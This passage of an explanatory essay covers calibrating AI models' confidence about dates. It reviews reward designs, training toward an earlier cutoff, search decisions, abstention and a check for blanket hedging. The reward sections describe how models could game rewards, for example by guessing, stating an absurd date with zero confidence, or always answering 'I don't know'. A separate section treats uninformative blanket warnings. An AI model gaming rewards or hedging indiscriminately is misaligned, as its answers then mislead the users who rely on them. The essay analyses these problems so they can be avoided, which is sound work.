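With CLIP, the last step added about 28 years to each end of a range. The best guesses were off by 66 years on average, compared with 144 for a method that ignored the picture. Two image models trained without captions did worse (87 and 102 years), which suggests that captions help a model learn what different periods look like.

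A much simpler method did almost as well as quantile regression. Schneider and Bell looked up the 50 most similar artworks and used the spread of their dates. This gave a Winkler score of 313, compared with 309 for quantile regression (lower is better).

The widening step relies on new pictures resembling the ones held back. This is a problem for news photographs, because the held-back set cannot include pictures that have not been taken yet.

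Schneider and Bell also warn that the system may have learned how museums collect, catalogue and digitise art rather than how art changed. It dated a 1961 pulpit design with religious subjects and old-fashioned ornament much too early, and a seventeenth-century still life more than a century too late. It also often seemed to fit non-Western objects into the history of European art. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so they don't show how common such errors are.

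A news archive could cause the same problem. If most of the old photographs in a training set come from news agencies and most of the new ones from phones, a model may learn to tell agency pictures from phone pictures. It could then wrongly judge al-Qattaa's 2025 photograph to be old because it looks like an agency picture.

A system can also give a probability for each period instead of a range of dates. *Chronologic* (2026) does this for written passages, using a small language model that divides its probability among 36 ten-year periods from 1680 to 2040. The periods extend past the present, so they can cover new text, but they are too long to show whether something is current.

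### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can teach chatbots to state their confidence. The model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing just as tests that count only exact hits do.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give both an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Their reward is

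reward = *r* − (*q* − *r*)²,

where *r* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The part they subtract is the Brier score.

| Answer | Confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 0.99 |
| Right | 30% | 0.51 |
| Wrong | 30% | −0.09 |
| Wrong | 90% | −0.81 |

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence *q* equal to *p*. The expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

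The log score is also proper, but it would not work here. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model could earn 0, which is higher, by dating a photograph of an iPhone to 1850 and stating a confidence of 0%. With the Brier score, the 50% answer earns 0.25 on average and the 1850 answer still earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. In two-thirds of them, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer were missing. They then measured the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, on similar questions and on six other tests:

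| Training | Gap on similar questions | Gap on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 points | 40 points |
| Ordinary reward | 37 points | 46 points |
| Ordinary reward, with a prompt to analyse its uncertainty | 34 points | 39 points |
| Calibration reward | 3 points | 21 points |
| Calibration reward, without the analysis | 9 points | 26 points |

The calibration reward hardly affected accuracy on similar questions (62.1%, against 63.0% with the ordinary reward). It helped far more than the prompt did, but the remaining gap of 21 points is large, so a developer shouldn't expect training on general questions to produce well-calibrated dates. The trained model also sometimes expressed high confidence in contradictory answers, as Grok did about Hana's photograph.

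Researchers have since tried other rewards. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states while reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that some proposed rewards aren't proper, so they don't necessarily encourage calibration. An example is a penalty equal to the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.42 on average by stating 70%, but only 0.30 by stating 100%.

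*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several rewards for training a model to forecast events. On 965 new questions, every trained version was better calibrated than the original model. The version trained with the log score had the lowest calibration error, probably because a forecaster has to give a probability for a fixed question and can't switch to an absurd answer.

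### Using a date score as the reward

For dates, the reward could be based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which gives credit for being close. The model could assign probabilities to periods such as the past day, week, month and year, and get a higher reward for a lower CRPS. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) used a similar reward to train GPT-OSS-20B to predict how fast a program would run, with ranges of speed instead of periods of time.

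The model doesn't have to state probabilities at all. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, ask for the same number several times and treat the spread of the answers as the model's uncertainty. The score for a set of answers is

score = ½ × (average distance between answers) − (average distance from the truth),

where the first average covers every pair, including each answer paired with itself. To reward an individual answer, they measure how much the score drops when they remove it.

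Suppose a photograph is from 2020 and the model answers 2018, 2019 and 2023. The table compares this method with a reward based on each answer's squared error:

| Answer | Squared-error reward | Reward from the set of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | −4 | 0.11 |
| 2019 | −1 | 0.36 |
| 2023 | −9 | 0.36 |

The answer 2023 is the furthest from the truth, but it gets the same reward as 2019 because it is the only one on the later side. The squared-error reward would push all the answers towards one year, even when the picture doesn't support that precision.

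Park, Chae and colleagues tested this on predictions about computer code and molecules. The share of true values that fell within the model's 90% ranges differed from 90% by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 15 after ordinary fine-tuning and 42 with the squared-error reward.

There seems to be no published attempt to train a language model on dates with a calibrated reward of either kind. The closest work is by Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Time-R1*, who rewarded a model for naming the month of a news event. The reward for accuracy is

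e^(−*α* × *d*),

where *d* is the error in months and *α* is between 0.07 and 0.1. At 0.1, an exact answer earns 1, an error of three months earns 0.74 and an error of a year earns 0.30.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on New York Times headlines and summaries from 2016 to 2023. Its average score on four date-related tasks rose from 0.24 to about 0.65, slightly above that of a DeepSeek model more than 200 times its size. But the reward used in training doesn't teach calibration. If the model considers June 2018 and June 2025 equally likely, naming either one earns about 0.5 on average, and saying it is unsure earns no credit. Replies such as "none" lose points.

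### Keeping to an earlier date

Some researchers train models to answer as if the present were an earlier date. This is useful for testing an investment strategy on past data, because a model that uses knowledge from after that date would spoil the test. Using such knowledge is called "leaking".

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, trained models to criticise answers instead of imitating good ones. Each training example contained a question, a cutoff date and a possible answer. GPT-5.4 wrote a short critique of each answer, checking whether it used information from after the cutoff and ending with a verdict of right or wrong. Smaller models learned to write these critiques, but in the test they answered questions directly.

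The test had two parts. One asked for the exact date of an unexpected event, with a cutoff 1, 14 or 30 days before it happened. The other asked for Wikipedia-style facts about a topic as of an earlier year. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Event dates leaked | Wikipedia-style claims leaked | Wikipedia-style claims accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff in the prompt | 76.8% | 21.8% | 61.7% |
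| Prompt with a self-check | 29.5% | 22.0% | 62.8% |
| Training on good answers | 35.5% | 20.8% | 62.2% |
| Training on critiques | 0.8% | 14.0% | 66.2% |

Ding and colleagues report that leakage fell by an average of 41.89 percentage points compared with the plain prompt. It fell by 76 points for event dates but only 8 points for the Wikipedia-style claims.

The result for event dates is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would score perfectly. The prompt allowed that reply, and the cutoff always came before the event. The Wikipedia-style task is a better test because it also measures accuracy. When the researchers replaced the critiques for this task with general fact-checks that ignored the cutoff, leakage went back up to 22.0% and accuracy fell to 61.8%, so the critiques' attention to dates seems to matter.

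A developer can also reduce leakage without training. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked models to write one or two short sentences before answering. In these sentences, the model either restates its cutoff ("self-recall") or gives relevant facts with their years ("question-recall").

The hardest questions were about plans that later changed. Morocco was due to host the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations, but Equatorial Guinea hosted it instead. With a 2010 cutoff, the right answer is Morocco. On questions like this, self-recall followed by question-recall raised Llama-3.3-70B's success rate from 39% to 59% and GPT-4o's from 51% to 66%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its rate to 25%. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning brings up more facts from after the cutoff.

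They also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The two recall steps raised the average success rate from 72% to 90%. But the correct answer was "No" at every cutoff they scored, so always answering "No" would have earned 100%.

Both studies train a model to ignore information it has learned. A chatbot used in December 2026 has the opposite problem, because it has to allow for events that happened after its training data ends. Learning to reject anything after a given date could make this problem worse. If a model still treated 2024 as the present, it might reject genuine news from 2026.

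Developers could adapt the critique method, though. They could show the model a training cutoff of September 2024 and the answer "That didn't happen" to a question about an event in January 2026. The critique would explain that the model couldn't know from memory whether the event happened.

### Expecting time to have passed

Anthropic gives the clearest published guidance on date uncertainty in Claude's system prompt, where it tells Claude to answer as someone from its cutoff month would when talking to a person in the present. The Claude API doesn't include that prompt, but training could teach a model to expect the same gap between its cutoff and the present without it.

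One way to make a model less certain about dates is to train it on a written guideline or on documents about how people use language models. Such a document could explain that people will use the model for months or years after its training data end, and that many surprising things will happen in that time. It could add that if the model doesn't remember a recent event, that is not evidence that the event didn't happen.

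Developers can also train a model on example conversations. A developer who plans to release a model five months after its training cutoff and offer it for a year could set these conversations five to seventeen months after the cutoff. Some should leave out the date, so that the model learns to estimate it and give a range. The developer could use real news from the months before release, with search results attached. Adding invented stories that are just as surprising but poorly supported would keep the model from learning to accept everything.

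There is little evidence on how well either approach works. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the years in fine-tuning data largely determine the year a model states, but the verbs the model uses mostly didn't change to match. Training on a document about the passage of time might likewise change what a model says about the date without changing how it judges a strange headline.

The second stage of Liu and colleagues' training comes closest to a direct test. They trained their model on 7,000 real articles from January to July 2024, then on about half as many invented ones dated from August 2024 to February 2025. When dating real news from those later months, the model scored higher than every model they compared it with.

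Part of this success may come from learning which months to expect. If the test articles were spread evenly over the seven months, always answering "November 2024" would earn about 0.85 out of 1 for accuracy. Learning the expected months would help a chatbot that still answers as if it were 2023, but it doesn't show that the model can work out when an event happened. A model trained on a fixed set of months would also need retraining as time passed.

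### Deciding when to search

Training can also change when a model searches. Developers often subtract a small amount from the reward for each search to save time and money. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that applying this penalty to every question can discourage necessary searches. Its method penalises a search only if the question doesn't require one.

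*SAAS* (2026) identifies which questions need a search by having the model attempt them with and without searching. It repeats the comparison throughout training, because the model may learn to answer some questions from memory.

Neither method accounts for facts that change after training. A model may not need to search for who leads Venezuela during training, when its stored answer is still correct, but may need to a year later. If training penalises searches on such questions, the model learns to skip them even when its stored answer is out of date. Developers could avoid this by exempting any question whose answer might change from the penalty.

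*Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to recognise when its search results are insufficient. The model learned to make more varied searches, while two earlier methods led to less varied searches as training went on. This could help a model date a picture when the first search result is an undated copy.

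### Learning to abstain

If searching doesn't settle the question, the model should be able to decline to answer. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about periods of time, including some questions that had no answer. For example, Anna Karina wasn't married from 1966 to 1967, but when asked who her spouse was in those years, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre.

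The model earned up to 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for correctly replying "No Answer". It earned nothing for declining a question that had an answer, or for answering one that didn't. Replies in the right format also earned a small bonus. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way had a rate of exact answers 3.5 to 5.8 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. It was also better at recognising unanswerable questions than a version trained only on examples.

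However, the reward still favours answering. If the model has one possible answer, and the only alternative is that the question has none, answering earns more on average whenever that answer has more than a one in three chance of being right. A news editor checking a photograph would want the model to be much surer before answering. Zhou, Jin and colleagues also found a trade-off between accuracy and abstention, and describe finding the right reward and mix of training questions as unsolved.

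### The objection to hedging

A model trained to doubt dates might add a warning to every reply that the picture could be old and that the user should check other sources. The warning would then give no information about any particular picture, and people would probably stop reading it.

A warning that a picture may be old is useful if the model gives it more often when the evidence is weak or suggests the picture is old. Suppose a model receives 500 old pictures and 500 new ones. If it adds "This may be old" to all 1,000, a picture with the warning still has a 50% chance of being old. If it adds the warning to 400 of the old pictures and 50 of the new ones, 89% of the pictures with the warning are old, compared with 18% of those without it.

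A calibrated reward favours the second model. A model that always gives a 50% chance that a picture is old has a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), while one that gives 89% with the warning and 18% without it scores about 0.13. The objection therefore applies more to rewards for cautious wording, or to tests like Ding and colleagues' event-date questions, where a model can succeed by always giving the same cautious reply.

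Developers can check for blanket hedging by changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes. Without search, a model with a 2024 cutoff should reply that it can't tell whether US forces captured Maduro in January 2026. If it then searches and finds that both governments have confirmed the capture, it should say that the capture happened, without hedging. It also shouldn't hedge about the date of a photograph when a news agency has confirmed it, or about today's date when the system prompt gives it.
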